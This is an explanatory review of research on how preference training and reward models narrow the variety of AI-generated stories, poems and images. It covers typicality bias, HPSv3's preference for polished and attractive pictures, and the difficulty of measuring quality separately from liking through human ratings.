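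If two endings are equally good, the quality term is the same for both, so only the exponent changes their odds. Suppose the model writes ending A 60% of the time and ending B 40% of the time before training, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The exponent is 1 + α/β = 7, so the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁷, or about 17, and the model writes A about 94% of the time after training. With a stronger penalty of β = 0.6, the exponent would be 2 and A would rise only to 69%.

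Raters with this bias would choose A over B just 56% of the time, according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the bias more faithfully. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more ratings of the same kind would not help either.

An experiment with random numbers shows a similar pattern. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, with 7 slightly ahead. After Meta's further training, the models answered 7 most of the time. Training had exaggerated a small existing lead, even though 7 was no better an answer than any other number.

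### Estimating the bias

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of model responses rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more predictable response was also rated more helpful. They measured predictability with two base models, which gave α values of 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

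Of two answers matched for correctness, one may still be clearer or better organised, and if clear writing also tends to be predictable, α partly reflects real quality. In four other collections, the preferred response was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time, but the researchers did not match those pairs for quality, and GPT-4 judged the responses in one of the collections.

A bigger problem is that the derivation uses the probability of the whole text, whereas the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. If the two endings are each 20 tokens long, the difference between them is 20 times smaller on the averaged scale. With the same α and β, the exponent is then 1.3 instead of 7, and A rises from 60% to only about 63%. The 94% figure would apply to a single-token response.

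The bias could still matter a great deal when two texts differ throughout, as a plain story differs from an experimental one. If one text is a standard deviation more predictable than the other, a β of 0.1 would multiply its odds by more than 30. The measured bias is therefore strong enough to push a model towards a conventional style, but too weak to explain why it would prefer one ending over others in the same style.

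### Pleasant poems and original poems

West and Potts provide more direct evidence than HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, because their raters chose between poems. The poems were four lines long and about coffee, sleep, the weather or smartphones. They came from the largest Llama 3.1 base model West and Potts tested and from two versions of it with further training, one by Meta and one by the Tulu project. For each topic, raters compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five from each model. In separate tasks, they chose which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

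On all four topics, the base model wrote the most original poem and one of the further-trained models wrote the most pleasant. The most original poem about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of the Tulu poems begins "Rich aroma fills the air". Poems' preference ranks had a correlation of 0.34 with their pleasantness ranks and −0.08 with their originality ranks.

A reward model trained on these preferences would reward pleasantness a little and originality not at all, even though raters could recognise originality when asked. The study is small, with 720 comparisons of 60 poems. Different people may have done the three tasks, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred a poem they themselves thought unoriginal. Originality also isn't the same as quality. The base model's poems mostly ranked low for preference, and some may just have been odd.

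### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story using five slightly different prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story". They ran each prompt 1,000 times per model, which gave 20,000 stories. The models were small, recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI.

Of the stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

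The obvious explanation is that the models were trained on many stories about lighthouse keepers called Elias. The researchers tested this by counting the words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the public training data of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's model. "Post-training" is all training after next-token training on general text, including preference training.

| Uses per million words | Generated stories | Contemporary novels | Fiction in Olmo's general text | Stories in Olmo's post-training data |
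|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The 11 words are far less common in all of these sources than in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the instruction data to 8.0% among the preferred responses in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for a final round of reinforcement learning. The rise may be a clue, but the words were still rare at every stage. The other three companies keep their data secret, so the finding covers only one of the four models.

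Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but have not tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, which are common in the post-training stories, and that the lighthouse keeper is what remains. Typicality bias is not a full explanation either. With an exponent of 7, a name that started at 2% when 98 others had 1% each would rise to 57%. But generated stories averaged 640 words, and a single name hardly changes the average predictability of a text that long. Even if something magnified a small lead, it would still be unclear why Elias had it.

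In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, and Elias and Elara were again among the most common names. When the researchers banned the usual names, the models concentrated on new ones. Removing the lighthouse stories from the training data might therefore just make another setting common.

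### Stock rhymes and unused ones

Poems show the same habits, even when the requests are much more specific. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), Matthews and Hamilton generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits were specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

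The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all the rhymes a model used, compared with about 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems by humans. Part of that difference comes from the size of the collections, since a million poems contain more distinct pairs, so the top 1% includes more of them.

But each model used between about 9,800 and 20,000 different rhyming pairs at least once, so the models had evidently learned far more rhymes than they usually chose. Training that makes likely choices likelier without erasing the others would produce this pattern. Because the researchers tested only finished models, the poems cannot show which part of training is responsible.

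### Where the variety disappears

To find the stage responsible, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each stage. The instruction stage, in which a model learns from example responses, comes before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by one of the Tulu project's models differed in meaning at each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made similar measurements for two versions of Olmo 3: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

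| Model and task | Lost in instruction training | Lost in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | 54% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 Think, average of 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's variety. In all three cases, instruction training removed more of that variety than preference training did. The Think model learned from the answers of just two other AI models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this is why it narrowed so early. The Instruct model's examples came from more sources.

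*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that preference training tends to make a model's writing less varied, while training on examples can raise or lower its variety towards that of the examples. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating a user's message from the model's reply also make open-ended outputs more alike, even at settings meant to increase randomness.

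In the Olmo results, the finished models' stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's but used a wider range of words. The researchers generated 16 stories for each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different in meaning. The number fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the finished versions. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. These results are weak evidence about human typicality bias, because AI models produced or judged much of the preference data.

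Losing some of this variety probably did no harm, since a base model may ramble or ignore the prompt. In one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop in variety came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from removing wrong ones. Stories can't be tested for correctness, so it is hard to say how many of the stories a model no longer writes were worth reading.

### Does training have to produce kitsch?

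Klinge and colleagues call kitsch "an almost necessary consequence" of how developers now train language models. They base this on the models' lack of artistic intention and on two kinds of training. Next-token prediction rewards common continuations, so the style is conventional. Love and grief are also more common in the training text than subtler feelings, so the stories use stock emotions. Preference training then adds mass appeal. Klinge and colleagues find it hard to imagine a training method that would avoid kitsch.

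A model minimises its prediction errors by matching how often each continuation occurs, not by always choosing the most common one, so the argument about prediction is weaker than it looks. If one writer in a hundred follows "eyes that shine like" with something strange, an ideal model does so 1% of the time. Klinge and colleagues note that some programs discard unlikely words when generating text, but developers can change that setting. In the poetry contests, the model trained only on prediction also wrote the most original poems. Those poems were judged only against other AI poems, so they may still have been conventional by a poet's standards.

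The lighthouse stories are evidence against the claim that models mainly repeat the most frequent topics in their training text, since such models would rarely write about lighthouse keepers. The stories could still be kitsch, because a subject that is unusual in novels can also be sentimental.

Preference training favours whatever raters choose, which need not be what is pleasant. If editors compared stories and picked the more original one, the same procedure would reward originality, as far as the editors could recognise it. It would also narrow the model towards the majority's idea of originality, and might produce many stories with the same twist. Mass appeal therefore comes from who the raters are and what developers ask them, but the method itself causes some of the sameness.

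The results of fine-tuning on an author's books are the hardest to reconcile with the strong version of the claim. Chakrabarty and colleagues took GPT-4o, which had already been through preference training, and trained it further on next-token prediction using such books. Trained readers had rejected the model's prose before this fine-tuning, but afterward they preferred it to human writers' prose. Next-token prediction, which supposedly makes prose conventional, had made it less conventional because the examples were different.

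A defender could answer that the fine-tuned model only replaced general conventions with one author's. Kitsch borrows styles that other artists invented, and a model imitating Tony Tulathimutte does the same. No one asked the readers whether the excerpts were kitsch. The reversal therefore shows that training a model need not produce prose that trained readers reject, but it doesn't show whether training can produce a new style.

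Klinge and colleagues tested only the finished GPT-4o, so their experiment cannot show which stage of training made its stories seem kitschy. The Allen Institute publishes a version of Olmo 3 from every stage. Researchers could give readers stories from each version and from a copy fine-tuned on a single author, then ask the same questions about kitsch and enjoyment. If preference training is the main cause, the stories should become kitschier and more enjoyable at that stage. If the base model's coherent stories already seem just as kitschy, next-token prediction would be the better explanation.

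## What do image reward models reward?

Image reward models tend to give high scores to polished pictures of pleasant subjects, such as attractive faces. Some do so even when the prompt asks for the opposite, so a picture that ignores the prompt can outscore one that follows it. The strength of this tendency varies a lot between models.

### How HPSv3 learns to score pictures

HPSv3, the third version of a reward model called Human Preference Score, takes a picture and its prompt and produces a score, usually between about 0 and 15. Ma, Shui and colleagues (*HPSv3*, 2025) trained it on about 1.5 million pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, and people had chosen one. As with text, training adjusts the model until the chosen pictures usually score higher.

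The researchers screened the annotators for the pairs they collected themselves. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs, and applicants had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 out of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Then 9 to 19 annotators compared each new pair, and the researchers used it for training only if its confidence score was at least 0.95. The score could be higher than the share of annotators who agreed. In one example, eight out of nine agreed and the score was 0.98, but a pair that divided the annotators would fail.

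Suppose 12 annotators compare a sharp photograph of a fishing boat with a blurred, grainy one. If seven prefer the sharp one, the researchers discard the pair, and the five who preferred the blurred one have no influence on HPSv3. If all 12 prefer the sharp one, the pair stays in and trains HPSv3 to score blurred images lower. Someone who often prefers blurred pictures might not have passed the entry test, unless the artists shared her taste. The two story endings that split raters 60 to 40 would not have reached the training data either.

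A good reason to discard such pairs is that a split vote can also come from careless annotators. In two examples from Ma and colleagues, annotators took about 6 and 10 seconds on average to choose. At that speed, they were probably responding mostly to what was easy to take in.

The annotators were also fairly young, with 89% aged 18 to 40 and the largest group (39%) aged 21 to 30. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage because young people know current fashions.

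This screening can't fully explain HPSv3's preferences, because only 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs went through it. A filtering model picked another 250,000 from an older collection. The remaining 620,000 came from two other collections and from the choices of Midjourney users, who didn't have to pass a test.

HPSv3's annotators were told to weigh detail, artistry and other qualities and "choose the one you prefer", and not to judge only by how well a picture matched the text. HPSv3 therefore predicts a preference in which following the prompt counts but can be outweighed by other qualities.

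### Asking for an ugly picture

The conflict appears when someone wants a picture that most people would not choose. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* with 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four features, such as lighting, colour or emotion, and had a language model rewrite the caption to specify bad versions of them. One rewritten prompt described a blurry, flat picture of a pizza, and others described bleak or chaotic scenes.

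Ten image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against the original caption, as a measure of conventional appeal. If a generator follows the rewritten prompt, the picture it makes from that prompt should score much lower than the one it makes from the original caption.

| Generator | Average change in HPSv3 score |
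|---|---|
| Flux Dev | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev with further training for general appeal) | −1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | −5.2 |
| The same model, trained to score well on the reward model PickScore | −2.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | −4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 (a version of Stable Diffusion XL trained for appeal) | −4.2 |
| Google's Nano Banana | −9.4 |

An AI judge also decided which of the two pictures better fitted the rewritten prompt. About 64% of the time with DanceFlux, the picture made from that prompt fitted it no better than the ordinary one.

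The other comparisons are less clear. Playground's scores fell as far as Stable Diffusion XL's, though from a higher starting point. The PickScore-trained model's pictures stayed more polished than its base model's, but the AI judge did not score it significantly lower. Training for general appeal can therefore make a generator ignore requests for ugliness, but how far depends on the training.

Guo and colleagues then had each reward model score both pictures against the rewritten prompt, and checked how often the picture that fitted better got the higher score. HPSv3 picked correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its predecessor HPSv2.1 managed 57%, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. Two older models that match pictures with text, CLIP and BLIP, reached 91% and 97%, although they had no training on preferences. The AI judge determined which picture fitted better, and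 its ratings agreed closely with those of human raters.

Guo and colleagues conclude that reward models do very poorly at this task. That is fair for HPSv3, but PickScore did as well as GPT-5-Chat, the outside comparison in their study. BLIP, a small model without preference training, could handle the prompts, which suggests that their difficulty does not explain HPSv3's poor performance.

The same pattern appeared with emotions. The researchers generated pictures of happy people and edited them to look sad, angry or afraid, while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. This preference matches Ortlieb and Carbon's account of kitsch, which they think should include only positive emotions.

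### Real photographs and *The Scream*

The ugly AI pictures could just have been bad pictures, so Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, strange exposure or similar effects from a database of images from photography websites. For each photograph, an AI model wrote one prompt that described both the content and the style, and another that described only the content. An image generator made a clean picture from the second prompt, and HPSv3 scored the photograph and the clean picture against the first prompt.

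On average, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher, even though that picture lacked the style the prompt asked for. The difference was 13.2 points for photographs that imitated damaged or ageing film. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 5.90 corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a person would choose the clean picture. HPSv3 also estimates the uncertainty of each score, and accounting for it would lower that figure. But HPSv3 was trained largely on pairs that people agreed about, so it had little chance to learn where people disagree.

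Some of the 5.90 points could reflect a general advantage for AI pictures over photographs. Comparing ordinary sharp photographs with AI versions in the same way would measure that advantage. It may be small, because HPSv3's training data included nearly 58,000 attractive photographs as examples of high quality.

The paper's best-known example is weaker evidence. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI pictures can score between 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues add on their conference poster that Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73.

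HPSv3's training formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. This gives no firm basis for comparing pictures with different prompts, so we can't safely conclude that HPSv3 ranks glossy AI portraits above *The Scream*.

Adding 6 points to HPSv3's score for every picture of a screaming figure would raise *The Scream* to 11.23, but it wouldn't change the differences between those pictures or the model's predictions about which of them people prefer. Ma and colleagues rank generators by their average scores, but every generator in that ranking worked from the same prompts.

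This problem also affects a larger test, in which about 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86. That average would fall between HunyuanDiT (8.19) and Stable Diffusion 3 (5.31) in Ma and colleagues' table of generators, but the paintings had their own captions rather than the generators' prompts. The photograph test avoids the problem because both pictures in each pair had the same prompt.

To test HPSv3 properly with *The Scream*, researchers could describe the painting in a prompt, generate a polished picture from that prompt and score both. Even if the painting scored lower, HPSv3 might still correctly predict what people would choose, since many people who had never seen the painting might well prefer the polished version for their wall. The painting's score of 5.23 does show that a picture can have great artistic value without a high score. A developer who used HPSv3 to remove training images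 scoring below 8 would remove *The Scream*.

### Attractive faces

People's ratings of a portrait can depend on who is in it. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated how attractive each face was.

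The researchers compared the two real photographs in each set, where AI mistakes could not affect the ranking. Participants tended to rank the more attractive person's photograph higher under both instructions, though less so when asked to judge quality. Asking about quality therefore reduced the influence of their liking for the face but did not remove it. Kulka similarly complains that kitsch gets its appeal from its subject.

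Because participants rated attractiveness last, they may have called some faces attractive partly because they had just ranked them highly.

To see how this could affect public rankings of image generators, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate a contest scored with Elo ratings, a chess system that many AI leaderboards use. When they matched the more attractive AI faces against less attractive real ones, the AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly 67% of the time. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. Because the researchers selected these match-ups, the simulation shows that a leaderboard could go wrong in this way but doesn't establish that any existing one has.

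Next, they tested the reward models by using an image editor to vary 40 features of 100 faces, such as age, hair colour and attractiveness, one at a time. For four of the five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the feature most closely correlated with the score (0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS). For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30. Its annotators had instructions to judge fidelity, harmlessness and match to the text, so the lower correlation fits the effect of wording in the experiment with people.

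The editor may have changed more than the intended feature. The correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score fell to 0.35 for unedited photographs, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in their scores.

A reward model with this bias can work against the user's request. The researchers had the generator PixArt-α make images from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted each one in 20 steps to raise its HPSv2.1 score. The faces' average attractiveness, as estimated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. In a smaller test with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed the other way. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

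### A cat instead of a cockroach

Reward models can also favour typical examples of a category, much as students in the dot experiment preferred the most typical patterns. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built 45,400 pairs of pictures to test this. The prompt for one pair describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, which most people would consider a more typical animal, but the branch is wrong.

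On a sample of 900 pairs, people chose the correct picture for 91% of the animal prompts. PickScore gave it the higher score for 32%, HPSv2 for 25% and ImageReward for 52%. A model that did not detect the branch should get about half of these right, so ImageReward may have mostly missed it. The lower results for PickScore and HPSv2 suggest that something about the cat raised the score. Results for furniture, vehicles and other objects were similar. Roy and colleagues did not test HPSv3.

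The comparison with people is a little unfair. The six human judges were told to consider only how well the image matched the prompt and to ignore how common or attractive the subject was. Annotators who provide training data for a reward model choose the image they prefer, and many of them might pick the cat too.

PickScore and HPSv2 may have inherited their preference for typical subjects from CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures and which both models build on. CLIP had no preference training but chose correctly for only 25% of the animal prompts, so preference data may not be the main cause of this bias either. CLIP did well on the deliberately ugly pictures and showed no strong link with attractiveness, so those biases more probably come from people's choices. A reward model that avoids one bias can still have another. PickScore handled requests for ugliness well but did badly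 with cockroaches and faces.

### When the score replaces the goal

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes what happens when people let a simple measure replace what they care about. A relative of his went on holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it would not give them enough steps, and they cancelled dinners to reach their daily targets.

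Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens to a person or group whose values are rich or still developing. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. Someone who uses a step counter to get fitter isn't value-captured, by his definition, if she checks after a few months whether she feels better and stops using it if she doesn't.

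He objects that ready-made values may be a poor fit for the people who adopt them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He was much happier once he looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them gracefully.

Guo and colleagues argue that a single aesthetic score causes this kind of value capture. Developers start out wanting good pictures and end up wanting high-scoring ones, and users let the reward model judge for them. They also describe "reversed alignment", in which users who ask for grim pictures but keep getting pretty ones learn to stop asking.

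Nguyen's idea of value capture fits a team that says it cares about art but releases whichever version scores highest. It does not fit a team that trains on HPSv3 but changes its approach when every picture comes out glossy, which is a use of the score that Nguyen allows. The experiments cannot show how common either kind of team is, because they tested models, not developers. They also did not follow users over time, so reversed alignment is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by checking whether new users ask for fewer bleak or strange pictures after several months with a generator like DanceFlux.

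### Can users override the default?

Most people who type "a dog on a beach" probably want an attractive picture, so a generator that supplies one by default serves them well. People with other tastes lose little if they can ask for something else. Guo and colleagues accept that a general preference can be a reasonable default, but object when it overrides an explicit request.

A generator can make attractive pictures and still follow requests for ugly ones. Guo and colleagues say that Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image do both well, and Nano Banana changed its pictures the most in response to the rewritten prompts. DanceFlux users who ask for an ugly picture often won't get one. They can switch to another version of Flux, such as Flux Krea, whose developers trained it to their own taste, but they have to know that it exists.

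Midjourney's standard mode adds its own creative touches, and its raw mode turns off this "auto-pilot", according to the help page *Raw*. Midjourney's *Stylize* describes a slider that makes pictures either follow the prompt closely or look more artistic but less accurate. Users can also personalise the style. These controls are still available in version 8.2, the default since July 2026 (*Midjourney 8.2 Guide*, 2026).

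The help page describes only what the control is meant to do, and Midjourney was not among the ten generators that Guo and colleagues tested. Turning off the added styling also may not undo preferences the model learned in training. Someone who wants a flat, blurry pizza would still have to try it to find out whether it works. When it announced version 8, Midjourney said it was still working on the default look and asked users to help by clicking "I like this image" or "I don't like this image".

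## How can human ratings measure quality as well as liking?

Human ratings can measure quality if researchers ask about it directly, choose raters who can recognise it, and keep those answers separate from answers about enjoyment. This costs more than asking people which of two works they prefer. It also shows disagreement that a single vote would hide, because people often disagree as much about which story is deeper as about which they like.

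### Separate questions

The easiest improvement is to ask more than one question. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with car wheels in *Deconstructing Taste*. With help from professional designers, they chose nine style words, such as "rugged", "elegant" and "sporty". Participants saw two wheels at a time and picked the one that better represented a given word. The researchers blurred the logos and removed the colour so that brands would not influence the answers. They argue that choices between whole pictures show which picture people prefer but not which features made them prefer it.

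*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) applies a similar method to stories. It compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a task at length before answering. Seven students read 60 pairs of AI stories without knowing which model wrote each story. For each pair, they said which story was more authentic, empathetic, engaging, emotionally powerful and complex, and which they preferred overall.

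| Question | Chose DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) over DeepSeek-V3 | Chose GPT-5 (reasoning) over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Provokes more emotion | 61% | 71% |
| More complex narrative | 59% | 55% |
| More engaging | 39% | 59% |
| Preferred overall | 43% | 60% |

Each column covers 20 pairs and 140 answers per question. The students more often found R1's stories moving, yet they chose V3's slightly more often when asked which they preferred. A single preference question would have shown only a slight loss for R1. But of these eight figures, only the two for emotion are clearly different from 50%.

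People may not answer separate questions about liking and quality independently. For six of the seven students, at least one specific answer matched their overall preference fairly closely. Perhaps that quality decided their preference, or perhaps they picked a favourite and then rated it highly on everything else. Researchers can prevent one answer from influencing another by giving each question to different people, but then they can't detect a gap between what a person likes and what that same person judges to be good.

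Questions also need careful wording. In the kitsch pilot study, two groups understood "kitsch" so differently that their votes cancelled out, and raters could easily disagree about what "depth" means too. A question such as "Which story gave you more to think about?" is less open to interpretation.

### Trained raters

Professionally trained raters agreed with each other fairly often in the MFA study. But they are scarce and expensive, and they may share habits they learned in their training programmes.

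The seven students who compared the reasoning models all took a short course in the definitions of the five qualities, but their answers still agreed only slightly more often than chance. They studied English or psychology, and the researchers had picked them from 70 applicants, partly for their experience in reviewing stories. Their task may have been harder than the MFA readers' task, since both stories in each pair came from strong models.

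Researchers can also collect judgements that experts have already made. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces CreativePreferences, a collection of 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts. The paper uses the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's definition of a creative field as one where experts decide what is valuable without fixed criteria. By this definition, even mathematics and programming count, because people decide which papers win prizes and which code to accept.

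These judgements had real consequences, unlike a click in a survey. But they came from voters as well as editors and juries, and popular votes may reflect enjoyment rather than quality. Editors often know who wrote a manuscript, so the label effect can also influence their decisions. A developer would have to analyse each source separately to learn anything about quality.

### Rating again after a delay

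Researchers could test Hume's claim that superficial beauty soon grows dull by asking people to rate a story, then reread it a week later and rate it again. The Kinkade experiment did something similar with paintings, but nobody seems to have done it with AI-made stories or pictures.

A comparison of first and second ratings should include human-made works as well. Suppose a researcher picks the ten AI stories with the highest first ratings and finds that their average falls from 6.2 to 5.6 out of 7 on a second reading. Some of those first ratings were high by luck, perhaps because the reader was in a good mood, so the average would probably have fallen even if the stories had kept their appeal. If human stories that also started at 6.2 fall only to 6.0, the AI stories have lost more of their appeal.

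A second round roughly doubles the reading time, and some people won't come back. Those who do may remember their first answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Still, a second round would show which opinions are stable, which helps in interpreting disagreement.

### Individual tastes

Researchers can build a separate statistical model for each reader instead of averaging everyone's answers. When Marco and colleagues did this, the readers separated into two groups based on their choices alone, without any information about their expertise. Literature students appeared in both groups, which suggests they were somewhere between casual readers and critics.

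*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* used a similar method to estimate how much each quality counted towards each student's overall preference. Engagement and authenticity counted most for two of the students, while two others gave weight to nearly every quality. These estimates are rough because each is based on one student's answers to 60 pairs.

A model of one person's taste can predict her choices better than an average over many people can, but it doesn't measure the quality of what she chooses. If she likes short, cheerful stories, a writing program could use the model to give her more of them, whether or not the stories were good. To learn anything about quality, the researchers would also have to model her answers to a question about quality.

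### When seven raters disagree

On average, pairs of the seven students gave the same answer 53.9% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.070 across the six questions and 0.038 for overall preference.

With so little agreement, a majority vote is very unreliable. If four students choose one story and three choose the other, replacing one student can reverse the result. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of seven such raters would have a reliability of only about 0.34, and reaching 0.8, a common target, would take about 53 raters.

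The researchers think that the disagreement reflects real differences in taste. The students typically spent two to seven minutes on each pair, and their answers to the specific questions matched their overall preferences better than random clicking would. However, a student with no real preference could have picked a story almost at random and then favoured it on every question. The students could not record a tie, and only a second round could have shown whether they would choose the same story again.

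The paper cites three pairs on which all seven students agreed. If everyone had guessed, they would still have been unanimous on about one pair in 60 for any given question, so the three pairs are only weak evidence that the students could recognise a clearly better story.

Even so, reporting the spread of answers is more informative than reporting the winner. Reasoning models received 55% of the overall preference votes, and a developer who sees only that figure may conclude that readers hardly care which kind of model wrote the story. But individual students chose reasoning models between 37% and 80% of the time. HPSv3's developers took the opposite approach and discarded pairs on which their annotators disagreed.

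### Krea's case against averaging

The image company Krea responded to disagreement by deliberately choosing one taste. On 31 July 2025, Krea and the German developer Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea, a model meant to avoid the glossy "AI look". Krea's team believed this look came partly from mixing many people's preferences. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on the project, lists the resulting compromises as simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and a narrow range of colour treatments.

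A small example shows how mixing tastes could do this. Suppose that three people give four pictures these scores out of 10:

| Picture | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimalist drawing | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Grainy street scene | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Polished portrait | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The polished portrait is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of the other pictures by two votes to one. Preference training could widen that lead. The example works only because all three viewers find the portrait fairly good, and it would lose if two of them disliked it.

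According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, the FLUX.1 Krea team selected fewer than a million images that suited the style it wanted, then used preference data from its own raters, who understood the project's aesthetic aims. This method replaces the public's liking with that of a small group, so the result depends on how good that group's taste is. It still doesn't separate liking from quality.

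Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and says it matched the company's FLUX1.1 [pro] in tests of human preference. If so, a model with a narrow aesthetic can also please a wider public. But this is the developer's claim, and the tests measured only preference.

Krea released its next model, Krea 2, in May 2026. In its launch announcement, Krea (2026) complained that other models tend to produce something "polished, safe, and nice". The more detailed *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a shift in aim from a single strong style to a wide range of styles that users can choose from.

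When selecting images for a model's initial training, many developers keep those that an aesthetic model scores highly, which may exclude a deliberately blurred photograph. Krea used such scores only to remove extremely poor images. It also excluded AI-generated images from this stage because it found that even a small share of them biased the results.

Krea 2's preference training began with a large set of automatically generated pairs, then used choices by in-house raters who knew the model's weaknesses. A final stage used separate rewards for general aesthetics, following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding errors such as extra fingers. To score how well an image followed the prompt, the developers broke each prompt into requirements that a model could check one by one. Aesthetics got a single score, which Lee and colleagues describe as the main driver of this stage, and originality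 and depth were not scored separately.

Krea also trained a program to expand short prompts into detailed ones, but it tended to settle into one safe style. The team added a reward for visual differences among the pictures in a group. When the team reduced that reward too far, the variety quickly disappeared.

Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 ranked among the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis text-to-image leaderboard. The design-tool company Kittl tested the model on 124 prompts in June and July 2026. Kittl recommended it for illustration and for exploring styles, and gave it the lowest marks for realistic skin and lighting. These results can help a designer choose software, but they don't test Krea's theory. Testing it would require researchers to train two copies of the same model, one on a mixed public's choices and one on a small team's, and ask outside viewers separate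 questions about both.

### Can a model do the judging?

Human raters are slow, so developers increasingly use another model to judge which story is better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared ratings from people and one open model on 200 short stories. Half the stories came from Reddit users and half from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both kinds of judge rated the stories on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them.

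People saw little difference between the AI and human stories, giving them average creativity scores of 3.27 and 3.16 out of 5. The model gave every AI story a 5 for creativity and for five other qualities. Even among the human stories, its scores correlated only weakly with people's, with rank correlations of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

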